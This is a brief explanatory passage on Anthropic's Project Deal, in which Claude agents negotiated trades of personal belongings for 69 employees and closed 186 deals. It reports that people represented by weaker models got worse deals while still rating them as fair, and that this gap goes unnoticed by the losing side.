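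In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings with one another on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who would meet again at work, and closed 186 deals. People represented by a weaker model got worse deals on average than those represented by a stronger one, but rated their deals about as fair. A seller who doesn't know that the buyer's agent out-negotiated their own has no complaint to pass on, so the buyer's agent keeps its good reputation.
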